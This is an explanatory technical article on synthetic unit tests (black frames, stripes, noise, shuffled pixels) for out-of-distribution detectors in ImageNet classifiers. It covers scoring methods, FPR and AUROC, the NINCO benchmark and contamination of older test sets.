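# Synthetic Unit Tests for Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Image Classification

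## What an out-of-distribution detector is and what a unit test checks

An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list of classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides whether an image is unrelated to those classes, in which case the system should give no label. A synthetic unit test checks such a detector on a small set of computer-generated images of one simple kind, such as black frames, stripes or noise. None of these images shows an object from any class, so a sound detector should reject all of them. The result is the share that the detector wrongly accepts.

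The need for rejection follows from the way classifiers arrive at a label. Take a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written $f_k(x)$ for class $k$. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

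These probabilities sum to one for any image, so even a black frame from a camera with its lens cap on gets a most probable label. Ideally all 1,000 logits would be equal for such a frame, giving each class a probability of 0.1%, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this because every training image belongs to some class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, name driving and medical diagnosis as areas where this matters. A system that recognised such an input could switch to a redundant sensor or ask a doctor to look.

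An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows an object from at least one class that the classifier was trained to recognise, even in the background. Otherwise, it is out-of-distribution (OOD). ImageNet-1K has a class for bees but none for tulips, so a photograph of a tulip alone is OOD, while one of a tulip with a bee on it is ID, although most people would still call it a picture of a tulip. Poor image quality does not make an image OOD, so the classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog.

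### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

An OOD detector consists of a classifier, a scoring method that gives each image $x$ a single number $S(x)$, and a threshold $\tau$. By convention, a higher score means the image looks more like ID data. The detector accepts an image if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it otherwise.

Testers usually set the threshold using only ID images. They score a held-out set of these images, sort the scores and pick the value that accepts 95% of them. Suppose the five lowest scores among 20 ID images are 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.70, and the other fifteen are above 0.90. A threshold of 0.42 accepts 19 of the 20 images, which is 95%, and rejects the one that scored 0.31. Now suppose that ten OOD photographs score 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.29, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.88. The last three are above the threshold, so the detector wrongly accepts them.

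The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID at this threshold, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. These are false positives because "positive" means ID. Some publications call this rate FPR@95 or FPR95. The threshold does not depend on the OOD images, so a tester can set it once and use it for every kind of OOD image.

The choice of 95% is a convention. A stricter threshold would reject more OOD images and also throw away more good ones. To avoid having to choose, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of accepted ID images against the share of accepted OOD images as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it has a simple reading. It is the probability that a randomly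 chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) = S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and the ID image has the higher score in 187 of them, so the AUROC is 93.5%.

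The FPR and AUROC can lead to opposite conclusions about a detector when the test images are nearly identical, as they often are in a unit test. Suppose ten black frames that all score 0.47 replace the ten photographs. All ten exceed the threshold of 0.42, so the FPR is 100% and the detector would accept every such frame. But the AUROC is still 90%, because 18 of the 20 ID images score above 0.47. The FPR is therefore the more useful measure to read first in a unit test.

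### The scoring methods

A detector needs a method for computing $S(x)$ as well as a classifier and a threshold. *In or Out* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the standard set of unit tests, evaluated many network architectures and scoring methods. The nine methods below are enough to follow the results.

Logit-based methods use only the classifier's final outputs. The oldest of them is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

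$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on the intuition that a classifier tends to spread its probability over more classes when an image fits none of them well. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

MSP has an obvious gap, however. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so MSP discards the overall level of the logits. A three-class network with logits (10, 9, 0) and one with logits (2, 1, −8) both give an MSP of 0.73, although the evidence for the leading class looks much stronger in the first case. The maximum logit keeps that information by skipping the softmax:

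$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

The energy score keeps it too, and counts the evidence for all classes together:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

For the two networks above, the energy scores are 10.3 and 2.3. (In physics, the energy is the negative of this expression. Detectors flip the sign so that a higher score means more ID.) The energy score is at least the maximum logit and at most $\log K$ above it, about 6.9 for 1,000 classes, so the two methods often rank images alike.

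Feature-based methods use the output of the layer before the logits. For each image, this output is a vector $h(x)$, usually with several hundred to a few thousand entries, which are called features. The final layer only takes weighted sums of these features to compute the logits. An unusual image can produce an unusual feature vector but ordinary logits, and feature-based methods try to catch such images.

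The Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each class as a cloud around a mean $\mu_k$, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the shape of all the clouds. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$d_k(x) = (h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k d_k(x)$$

The inverse covariance makes a step count for more in a direction in which training features hardly vary. One difficulty is that images also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their class, and those differences enter the distance as well. The relative Mahalanobis distance therefore subtracts a background term $d_0(x)$, the same kind of distance measured to a single cloud fitted to all training images regardless of class:

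$$S_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = -\min_k \big(d_k(x) - d_0(x)\big)$$

An image now scores high if it lies closer to some class than its general oddness would lead one to expect.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines both sources of information. It finds the directions in feature space along which training images vary most and measures how much of $h(x)$ falls outside them. With $r(x)$ for that leftover part, computed after a fixed shift of the origin, the score is equivalent to

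$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ comes from the training data and brings the leftover part to the same scale as the logits. The method is in effect an energy score with a penalty for features that training images seldom produce.

The k-nearest-neighbours method (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and looks up the training image that is the $k$-th closest to the test image:

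$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $k$ counts neighbours, not classes. An image with few similar training images has a distant $k$-th neighbour and a low score.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vector and compares its direction with that of each class mean:

$$S_{\text{Cos}}(x) = \max_k \cos\big(h(x), \mu_k\big)$$

The softmax-scaled form, RCos, asks how far the best class stands out from the rest:

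$$S_{\text{RCos}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(h(x),\mu_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h(x),\mu_j)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. RCos also works for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", or without training on the specific classes. The user writes the class names as short texts, and the model picks the text that best fits the image. When RCos is used this way, the vector for each text replaces $\mu_k$, and the method is called maximum concept matching (MCM).

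These methods also differ in how much computation they need. The logit-based ones need a single pass of the test image through the network, while most feature-based ones first need statistics from the training data. *NINCO*, the code repository for Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's paper, notes that running every method on a new model takes considerable time because the whole ImageNet-1K training set must first pass through the model.

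The features also depend on how the network was trained. Many ImageNet-1K classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes. Developers then replace the network's final layer with one that has 1,000 outputs and continue training on ImageNet-1K. The definition of ID stays the same because the finished classifier has only 1,000 labels, but its features now reflect a much wider range of objects. Some of those objects may appear in OOD test photographs, which complicates comparisons between networks with and without pretraining. Synthetic images largely avoid this problem because an image such as a black frame belongs to no class in either collection.

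### From noise images to named unit tests

In programming, a unit test is a short check of one behaviour with a known right answer. For example, a function that sorts lists should return an empty list when given an empty list. Passing this test is little evidence that the function handles a million customer records well, but if the test fails, something is definitely wrong, and the programmer knows where to start looking. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, using small collections of simple sentences that each target one behaviour. One commercial system that judges whether a text is positive or negative failed on 76.4% of a set of simple sentences with negations.

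In a unit test for an OOD detector, the known right answer is always "reject". A trained network has no separate component for black frames that a tester could isolate, so the "unit" is a kind of input instead of a piece of code. The result is a rate rather than a simple pass or fail, because the images in a set vary a little and the detector may reject only some of them.

Researchers tested classifiers on noise long before anyone called it a unit test. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used both random noise and real photographs as OOD data. With two of their classifiers, noise was harder to detect than photographs, although a person would find it easier to dismiss. The first, trained on a collection of handwritten digits called MNIST, gave its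 predicted digit an average probability of 91% on Gaussian noise. MSP still reached an AUROC of 90% on noise, because real digits usually scored even higher, but it reached 95% on black-and-white photographs of animals and vehicles. For the second, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC was 88% on noise and 91% on photographs of scenes.

Hein and colleagues used less trivial noise. Half of their images started as uniform random noise and half as training images with shuffled pixels. They smoothed all of them with a Gaussian filter, which turns fine grain into soft blobs, and stretched the contrast back to the full range. On these images, an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, had an FPR of 81.8% with MSP. The same recipe gave an FPR of zero for a classifier of MNIST digits. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 82.7%, whereas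 Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported 97% with unsmoothed Gaussian noise. The two teams used different networks, so the smoothing may not explain the whole gap, but a detector's result on "noise" must be reported with the type of noise and the classifier.

Hein and colleagues also added their smoothed noise images to the training data and trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. The FPR on new noise images generated the same way fell from 81.8% to zero, but on CIFAR-100 photographs, which are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, it barely changed (71.5% to 72.0%). A single test of this kind is therefore narrow, because a network can learn to reject smoothed noise without getting better at rejecting unfamiliar objects.

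In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues turned these scattered checks into a named set of 17 "OOD unit-tests" for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They published it with NINCO, a hand-checked collection of OOD photographs, and meant the two to be used together, with the photographs measuring how well a detector copes with unfamiliar objects and the synthetic images exposing particular weaknesses. The download contains 400 images for each test, and Bitterwolf and colleagues supply a notebook for reproducing the images or changing the recipes. Each false acceptance therefore adds 0.25 percentage points to a test's FPR, and the 10% pass mark corresponds to 40 false acceptances. The photographs remain in use, for instance in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which describes NINCO's main set as a reliable benchmark for ImageNet-1K.

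## What an average benchmark score leaves out

Researchers usually compare OOD detectors by an aggregate score, such as the mean FPR over all classes in a benchmark. The lowest mean FPR that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured on NINCO was 27.5%, from a detector with a mean AUROC of 95.0%. This detector combines the Mahalanobis distance with ViT-B-384, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches) that was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and takes images of 384 by 384 pixels.

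This detector accepts roughly a quarter of the OOD images on average, but it accepts almost none from some classes and almost all from others. A complete failure on one kind of image would barely change the mean.

### One number for 64 classes

Suppose a tester added black frames to NINCO as a 65th class, and the detector accepted every one of them. The mean FPR would become

$$\frac{64 \times 27.5\% + 100\%}{65} = 28.6\%$$

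The mean FPR rises by only 1.1 percentage points, even though the detector would fail whenever something covered the camera. The second-best method on the same network, the relative Mahalanobis distance, has a mean FPR of 31.2%. Even if that method rejected all the black frames, its mean over the 65 classes would be 30.7%, so the detector that accepted them all would still rank first.

A partial failure could improve the score. If the detector accepted 20% of the black frames, its mean FPR would fall to 27.4%, because 20% is lower than its average on photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that an FPR of 20% might be very bad for single-colour images but would lose much of its significance in a mean.

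The black-frame example is hypothetical, since the Mahalanobis distance on this network rejects all of them. But ViM on the same network accepts every plain white image as in-distribution, and its mean FPR of 32.6% on NINCO is still the third best of eleven methods. Bitterwolf et al. therefore leave the unit tests out of the mean and report the number of failed tests next to it.

The results on photographs also vary widely. The Mahalanobis detector has an FPR of 0% on gramophones, sweet peas and several other classes, but 98% on the Galápagos fur seal, which the classifier often mistakes for a sea lion. Its FPR is at most 10% on 29 of the 64 classes and above 50% on 17. Only eight classes fall between 20% and 30%, so the mean of 27.5% describes most classes poorly.

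Some of the detector's other failures are harder to excuse than mistaking fur seals for sea lions, which many people would struggle to tell apart. The detector accepts 84% of the donuts, which the classifier confuses with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which the classifier confuses with burritos. Even the seals are distinguishable, since a vision transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the same photographs as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

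Comparing two means can mislead in the same way. On ViT-B-384, replacing MSP with the maximum logit lowers the mean FPR from 51.9% to 37.8%. The FPR falls from 76% to 12% on the redbreast sunfish, but it rises from 68% to 88% on Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo and from 76% to 91% on a salamander called the two-toed amphiuma. Most of the gain in the mean comes from classes that were already fairly easy. A user who expects salamanders would be better off with MSP, despite its higher mean FPR.

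Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class and plotting the distribution. For each FPR on the horizontal axis, the curve shows the share of classes with an FPR at or below that value. The area above the curve equals the mean FPR, so a reader can see the mean and the spread together.

### Averaging over classes or over images

"The FPR on NINCO" can refer to two different numbers. The published figures are means over the 64 classes, so every class counts equally. A tester can also compute one FPR over all 5,879 images, where larger classes count more. The two-toed amphiuma has 176 images and the Horse Hoof clam only 31, so the amphiuma counts almost six times as much as the clam in the second number. The same applies to the AUROC.

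According to a note in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, a documentation page for a Python library, metrics computed over the entire dataset differ slightly from the published ones for this reason. For the Mahalanobis detector above, weighting the class results by the number of images gives an FPR of about 26.8% instead of 27.5%. This difference is small, but some methods differ by just as little. Anyone comparing a new result with the published table should check that both use the same calculation.

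The choice matters much more when the test includes generated images. If a tester pooled 400 black frames that the detector had accepted with the NINCO photographs, the overall FPR would rise from 26.8% to about 31.5%. With 4,000 such frames it would be about 56%, although the detector would have the same defect. A script can produce any number of black frames, so the pooled result would depend mainly on how many the tester made. Reporting each unit test separately avoids this problem.

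### Why testers still need a mean

The mean is still useful for comparing detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined 26 trained classifiers with eleven scoring methods, which gives 286 detectors and more than 18,000 individual class results, too many to rank the detectors by reading through them. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, has a lower mean FPR than MSP on 22 of the 26 classifiers, which makes it a sensible method to try first on a new network.

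A mean is also more stable than the result for a single class. One more false acceptance among the 31 clam photographs raises the FPR for that class by 3.2 percentage points, but the mean over 64 classes by only 0.05. Small differences on individual classes may therefore be due to chance.

Unlike the unit tests, NINCO contains natural photographs. KNN on the pretrained ViT-B-384 passes all 17 unit tests, yet its mean FPR on NINCO is 62.7%, the worst of the eleven methods on that network. Testing only on black frames, stripes and noise would make this detector look excellent.

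### ID objects in OOD test sets

If a supposedly OOD test set contains ID objects, a detector's average score can fall because it accepts images that it should accept. To find out how common this ID contamination is, Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the most commonly used test sets for ImageNet-1K. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. The table gives the results for seven of the sets.

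| Test set | What it contains | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes such as fields and lagoons | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 1,000 classes selected by distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings | 41.6% |
| Textures | Objects that show one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images on which a classifier was confident | 20.2% |
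| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Photographs of 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of these errors are visible in the class names. Places has a class for hayfields, while ImageNet-1K has one for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit the ImageNet-1K class for mushrooms. Other errors can only be found by looking at the images. Photographs for the class "table knife" often include a plate, which is an ID object, and many of the striped objects in Textures are zebras.

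ID contamination makes every detector look worse than it is, especially the better ones. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is OOD, with oranges in the background, which are ID. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the MSP detector to accept the image, and the benchmark counted this as a false positive. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, missed the oranges and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image and the benchmark counted this as correct.

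To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects and evaluated the detectors again. On Species, the FPR of a pretrained ViT-B-224 (the same architecture with smaller input images) fell from 66.2% to 40.7% with MSP, and from 49.5% to 16.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the two methods had almost equal FPRs before cleaning (59.5% and 58.3%), but afterwards the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better, with 32.0% against 39.9% for MSP.

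The original numbers mean little. A detector that rejected every truly OOD image in Species and accepted 95% of the images with ID objects, as it should, would have a measured FPR of about 54% (0.57 × 0.95). That is worse than the 49.5% of the Mahalanobis detector, which is far from perfect.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test set. With the pretrained ViT-B-384, ViM has the lowest mean FPR on the older, contaminated sets, but the Mahalanobis distance has the lowest on NINCO. This change cannot be attributed to contamination alone, because NINCO also contains different classes. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, the two methods tie at 22.4%.

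### How NINCO avoids contamination, and why generated patterns need no check

Bitterwolf's team took 35 of NINCO's 64 classes from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs and twelve from four other existing datasets, and collected the remaining ten from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites. They looked for classes that were varied, difficult and not ID by definition. They did not choose at random, since there is no complete list of things that a classifier might encounter. The mean FPR on NINCO is therefore an average over deliberately difficult classes and does not estimate how often a detector will fail in use.

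A class counts as OOD only if it fits none of the keywords for any ImageNet-1K class. The orangutan class, for example, has the keywords "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species only. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan does not count as OOD because it still fits "orangutan". The northern elephant seal does count as OOD because it lacks the ears that distinguish sea lions.

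The team then inspected every image themselves. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes next to each photograph. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they were unsure. They also removed photographs that did not show the OOD object itself, such as pictures of animal tracks. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that software cannot replace this work, because a program that could reliably find difficult images without ID objects would already solve the benchmark's problem.

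Generated patterns do not need to be inspected for overlooked objects, because the recipe determines what is in the image. A black frame, for example, has no background in which a plate or an orange could appear. Even the unit tests that start from ImageNet photographs shuffle all the pixels, which preserves the colours but destroys the objects. If a detector accepts such an image, the tester can rule out that the classifier correctly recognised an object the labeller had missed.

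Generated patterns also avoid a disagreement about whether an image with both ID and OOD objects counts as ID, since a pattern such as a black frame is OOD under either definition. The contamination figures above assume that a single ID object makes an image ID. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) instead treats an ocean scene with a dog, which is ID, and a shark, which is OOD, as an anomaly. It counts a confident prediction of "dog" as a mistake, whereas accepting the image would be correct under the rule behind NINCO.

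### What recent papers report

Recent papers on new detection methods still use several of the sets in the table. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses NINCO, ImageNet-O and the newer ImageNet-OOD, and describes the categories in each as disjoint from the ID categories. But the hand check found ID objects in about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images. For some ImageNet-O categories, the overlap is clear from the names, as with pickles and the ImageNet-1K class for cucumbers.

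Dai and colleagues test on five collections, as does *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026). Both use SSB-hard and NINCO as "near-OOD" sets, whose classes resemble the ID classes, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as "far-OOD" sets. None of the three papers lists the 17 unit tests among its evaluation datasets. Three papers are too few to show what the whole field does, but they show that researchers can adopt NINCO's photographs without the synthetic images that Bitterwolf's team published with them.

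In discussing their main results, Dai and colleagues give an overall AUROC gain for each network and comment separately only on iNaturalist and SSB-hard. Their ablation study, which measures what each part of the method contributes, averages FPR and AUROC over all datasets, diluting individual failures further. If five collections count equally and NINCO's result is a mean over its classes, each NINCO class has a weight of about 0.3%. If a detector went from rejecting all the images in one of these classes to accepting all of them, the average FPR would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

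Dai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of SSB-hard to fine-grained differences between its classes and the ID classes. Contamination may be another reason, since the hand check found that 41.6% of the images in the original set show an ID object, so a good detector should accept them. To interpret a result on SSB-hard or Textures, a reader needs to know whether the researchers used the original images or a filtered version.

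Testers who use pytorch-ood have to load the unit tests separately, because its NINCO loader reads only the folder with the 64 photographic classes. The loader downloads the full archive, but the names of two other folders, one with the unit tests and one with samples from the older datasets, are in a code comment, which the program ignores.

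## Choosing the shifts and building the test images

A unit test begins with a suspected weakness specific enough that a script can generate images to test it. "The detector accepts frames whose lower half is black" is specific enough, while "the detector copes badly with damaged images" is too broad. Such suspicions often come from the application. In their paper on *ICONIC-444*, a collection of photographs from an industrial sorting machine, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) list corrupted data, sensor failures and insufficient illumination among the unexpected inputs that classifiers frequently meet. Their machine lights falling objects from behind with blue LEDs, so an empty view is plain blue. A tester working on that machine would want to test a blue frame as well as a black one.

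The tester then chooses one property to vary and keeps the others fixed. For the half-black frame, the property could be the share of the image that is black. A script that also changed the colours, added noise and moved the edge might still expose a failure, but the tester could not tell which change had caused it. The script should record its random seed and the parameters of every image so that the tester can later check what the accepted images have in common.

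Before scoring anything, the tester looks through the images for any that could pass for an ID class. Synthetic images have no stray objects in the background, but the pattern itself may depict a class. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention that an earlier team removed the bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled categories from the Textures dataset for this reason. ImageNet-1K has classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals, so a unit test made of drawn spirals would be hard to defend.

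*Monitizer* (2024), a paper on automating the design and evaluation of detectors, recommends comparing the network's prediction with the image, since familiar content may be hidden in it. The prediction can help a person notice a resemblance, but the person should decide which images to remove, because deleting every image with a confident prediction would remove the failures that the test is supposed to find.

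*Monitizer* also counts ID images with added noise as OOD data. These images still show ID objects, so a unit test instead uses noise generated from scratch or photographs altered to destroy the objects in them.

### The 17 recipes

The table gives the recipes that Bitterwolf and colleagues published. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel, each with a value from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A "random colour" means three independent values drawn uniformly from this range. "Blur" means a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and σ is the filter's width in pixels. Where a recipe lists several values, the script picks one at random for each image. Final values below 0 become 0, and those above 1 become 1.

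| Group | Test | How to make one image |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | Black | Set all channels to 0 |
| | White | Set all channels to 1 |
| | Shades of grey | Draw one value and use it for all three channels |
| | Monochrome | Fill the image with one random colour |
| Blocks and stripes | Tricolour | Split the image into three equal stripes, horizontal or vertical with equal probability, and give each a random colour |
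| | Primary tricolour | Use the same layout, but set each channel of each stripe to 0 or 1 at random |
| | Horizontal stripes | Split the image into 4, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 equal stripes, each with a random colour |
| | Vertical stripes | Do the same with vertical stripes |
| Pixel noise | Uniform noise | Draw each channel of each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1 |
| | Gaussian noise | Draw each channel of each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and σ = 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 |
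| | Rademacher noise | Set each channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| Smoothed noise and blobs | Smooth noise | Blur uniform noise with σ = 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 or 85, then stretch all channels together to the range 0 to 1 |
| | Smooth noise+ | Blur in the same way, then stretch each channel separately |
| | Smooth colour | Blur in the same way, draw a random colour c and a δ between 0.1 and 0.3, then rescale each channel so that 95% of its values lie between c − δ and c + δ |
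| | Blobs | Set each channel of each pixel to 1 with 70% probability and otherwise to 0, blur with σ = 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4, then set all values below 0.75 to 0 |
| Shuffled photographs | Shuffled pixels | Take a random ImageNet-1K validation image and put its pixels in random order |
| | Smoothed shuffled pixels | Shuffle in the same way, then blur with σ = 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 |

The flat images have no edges or texture, so a network can respond only to their brightness and colour. Black needs a separate test, even though it is one of the possible monochrome images, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found detectors that mostly pass the monochrome test and fail completely on black. This can happen because all three channels of a random colour fall below 0.1 with a probability of only 0.1%, so a set of 400 monochrome images contains 0.4 nearly black ones on average.

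Stripes add straight edges to flat colour. The primary tricolour test uses only the eight most extreme colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. All three stripes get the same colour by chance in one image out of 64 on average, or about six out of 400. A tester who wants only striped images would need to redraw these.

The three kinds of pixel noise have fine grain and no shapes. They share an average brightness of 0.5 but differ in contrast. The standard deviation of a channel is 0.29 for uniform noise and 0.5 for Rademacher noise. The contrast of Gaussian noise varies widely with σ. At σ = 0.05 the image looks like faint grain on grey. At σ = 0.5 about 32% of the values fall outside the permitted range and become exactly 0 or 1, which makes the image more like Rademacher noise.

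Noise types also differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. stimupy's *Visual Noise*, a guide to generating images for vision experiments, contrasts the spatial frequencies of white, pink and brown noise. The three pixel noises are white, meaning that fine and coarse variation are equally strong. Blurring removes the fine variation and leaves soft patches of colour. Pink noise has more coarse variation than white noise but keeps some fine grain, so it would fall between white and blurred noise and could be a useful extra test.

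Anyone who rebuilds the smooth tests needs to stretch the contrast before saving the file. Blurring white noise with a filter of width σ divides its standard deviation by about 3.5σ. For uniform noise and σ = 85, this leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.001, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are 0.004 apart. An image saved before stretching would be almost uniformly grey, and stretching it afterwards would only magnify rounding errors.

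The three smooth tests differ in how they restore the contrast. Smooth noise keeps the relative brightness of the channels, so one channel may cover only part of the range. Smooth noise+ stretches each channel to the full range, so it tends to produce stronger colours. This difference is largest for wide filters, which leave room for only a few patches per image. Smooth colour varies softly around one random colour, so it resembles a monochrome image.

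Blobs have sharp boundaries because the last step turns everything below 0.75 black. Changing σ changes both their size and their number. About 28% of the values in each channel stay above the cut-off at σ = 1.5, but only about 6% do at σ = 4, so an image with large blobs is also mostly black. If a detector accepts only these images, the black background is a possible cause.

Shuffling moves each pixel's three channels together, so no new colours appear and a photograph of a goldfish becomes orange noise. Unlike uniform noise, shuffled photographs have realistic colours, with many browns and greens and few bright purples.

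### How pairs of tests separate causes

A single failed test leaves several possible reasons. Comparing the result with that of a similar test can rule some of them out.

Grey and monochrome images are both flat, but they differ in brightness as well as colour. One grey image in ten is brighter than 0.9, while the average of three random channels exceeds 0.9 in only about one monochrome image in 220. ViM on the pretrained ViT-B-384 accepts 46% of the grey images but only 0.5% of the monochrome ones. This suggests that a lack of colour makes an image look more like ID data to this detector, but brightness may explain part of the gap, since the detector also accepts all white images. A tester can remove the brightness difference by pairing each random colour with a grey whose value equals the average of the three channels.

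Horizontal and vertical stripes are meant to differ only in orientation, but they also differ in thickness if the image is not square. In a 500 by 375 pixel file, a common size in ImageNet, ten vertical stripes are each 50 pixels wide and ten horizontal ones are each 37.5 pixels high. The vision transformer DeiT3-B-384, trained without extra data and used with MSP, accepts 34.8% of the horizontal images and 0.5% of the vertical ones. The modest difference in thickness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but testers can easily rule it out by drawing the stripes on a square image and rotating a copy by 90 degrees, which preserves the colours and stripe thickness.

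Comparing shuffled pixels with smoothed shuffled pixels isolates the effect of fine detail. With MSP, a ViT-B-384 without pretraining accepts 43.8% of the shuffled photographs but only 5.5% of the smoothed ones. Fine detail therefore seems to matter, but it cannot be the only reason, because the same detector accepts none of the Gaussian or Rademacher noise images. The realistic colours of the shuffled photographs may also contribute.

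The two versions in this pair also differ in contrast, because the recipe for smoothed shuffled pixels, unlike the one for smooth noise, doesn't stretch the contrast after blurring. A filter with σ = 1 reduces the contrast to about 28% of the original, and one with σ = 8 reduces it to less than 4%, leaving an almost flat image in the photograph's average colour. To find out whether the grain or the contrast matters, the tester can add a third version with reduced contrast but no blur.

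Other comparisons work in the same way:

- Monochrome against tricolour shows the effect of adding two edges.
- Tricolour against primary tricolour shows the effect of extreme colours.
- Uniform noise against smooth noise shows the effect of patch size, because both start from the same kind of noise. The stretching step changes the distribution of values as well, so a large difference needs a follow-up test.
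- Shuffled pixels against uniform noise shows the effect of realistic colours. The contrast of a shuffled image depends on the photograph and may also differ.

In the published set, each test has its own random colours and photographs, so a tester can compare the acceptance rates of two tests but not individual images. New tests that come in two versions, such as orange and grey, should use the same random draws for both. If an orange square then scores 0.3 and the matching grey square scores 0.6, the two images differ only in colour. A few dozen such pairs can reveal a small effect that might be missed with two separate sets of 400 images.

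### How many observations 400 files contain

Each of the 17 tests has 400 images, but some tests provide much more information than others. The black images differ only in width and height, so resizing makes them almost identical, and a detector accepts either all or none of them. In the selected results in the main part of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper, every figure for black and white is 0% or 100%. Krumpl and colleagues use 12,500 images across 25 synthetic types, an average of 500 per type, but any number of black images would still amount to about one observation.

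The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise result. Suppose $n$ images fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For black frames, all 400 images form one group with a correlation of $\rho = 1$, so the effective sample size is 400/400 = 1. For 400 independent images, $\rho$ is zero, the effective sample size is 400, and an FPR of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which would be meaningless if applied to black frames.

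Uniform grey images differ only in brightness. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per channel, and 400 random draws cover only about 200 of them. A tester can instead generate all 256 grey images and see exactly which levels the detector accepts. This needs fewer files and leaves no sampling error.

A monochrome image is defined by three numbers, which give 16.8 million possible colours. Testing all of them is rarely practical, and 400 images cover the space only about as densely as a grid with seven values per channel. Suppose a detector accepts only colours in a region that makes up 0.1% of the range, such as the nearly black ones. A random set of 400 would have a 67% chance of missing that region. A regular grid with extra points near black, white and the pure colours would be a better way to search for such failures.

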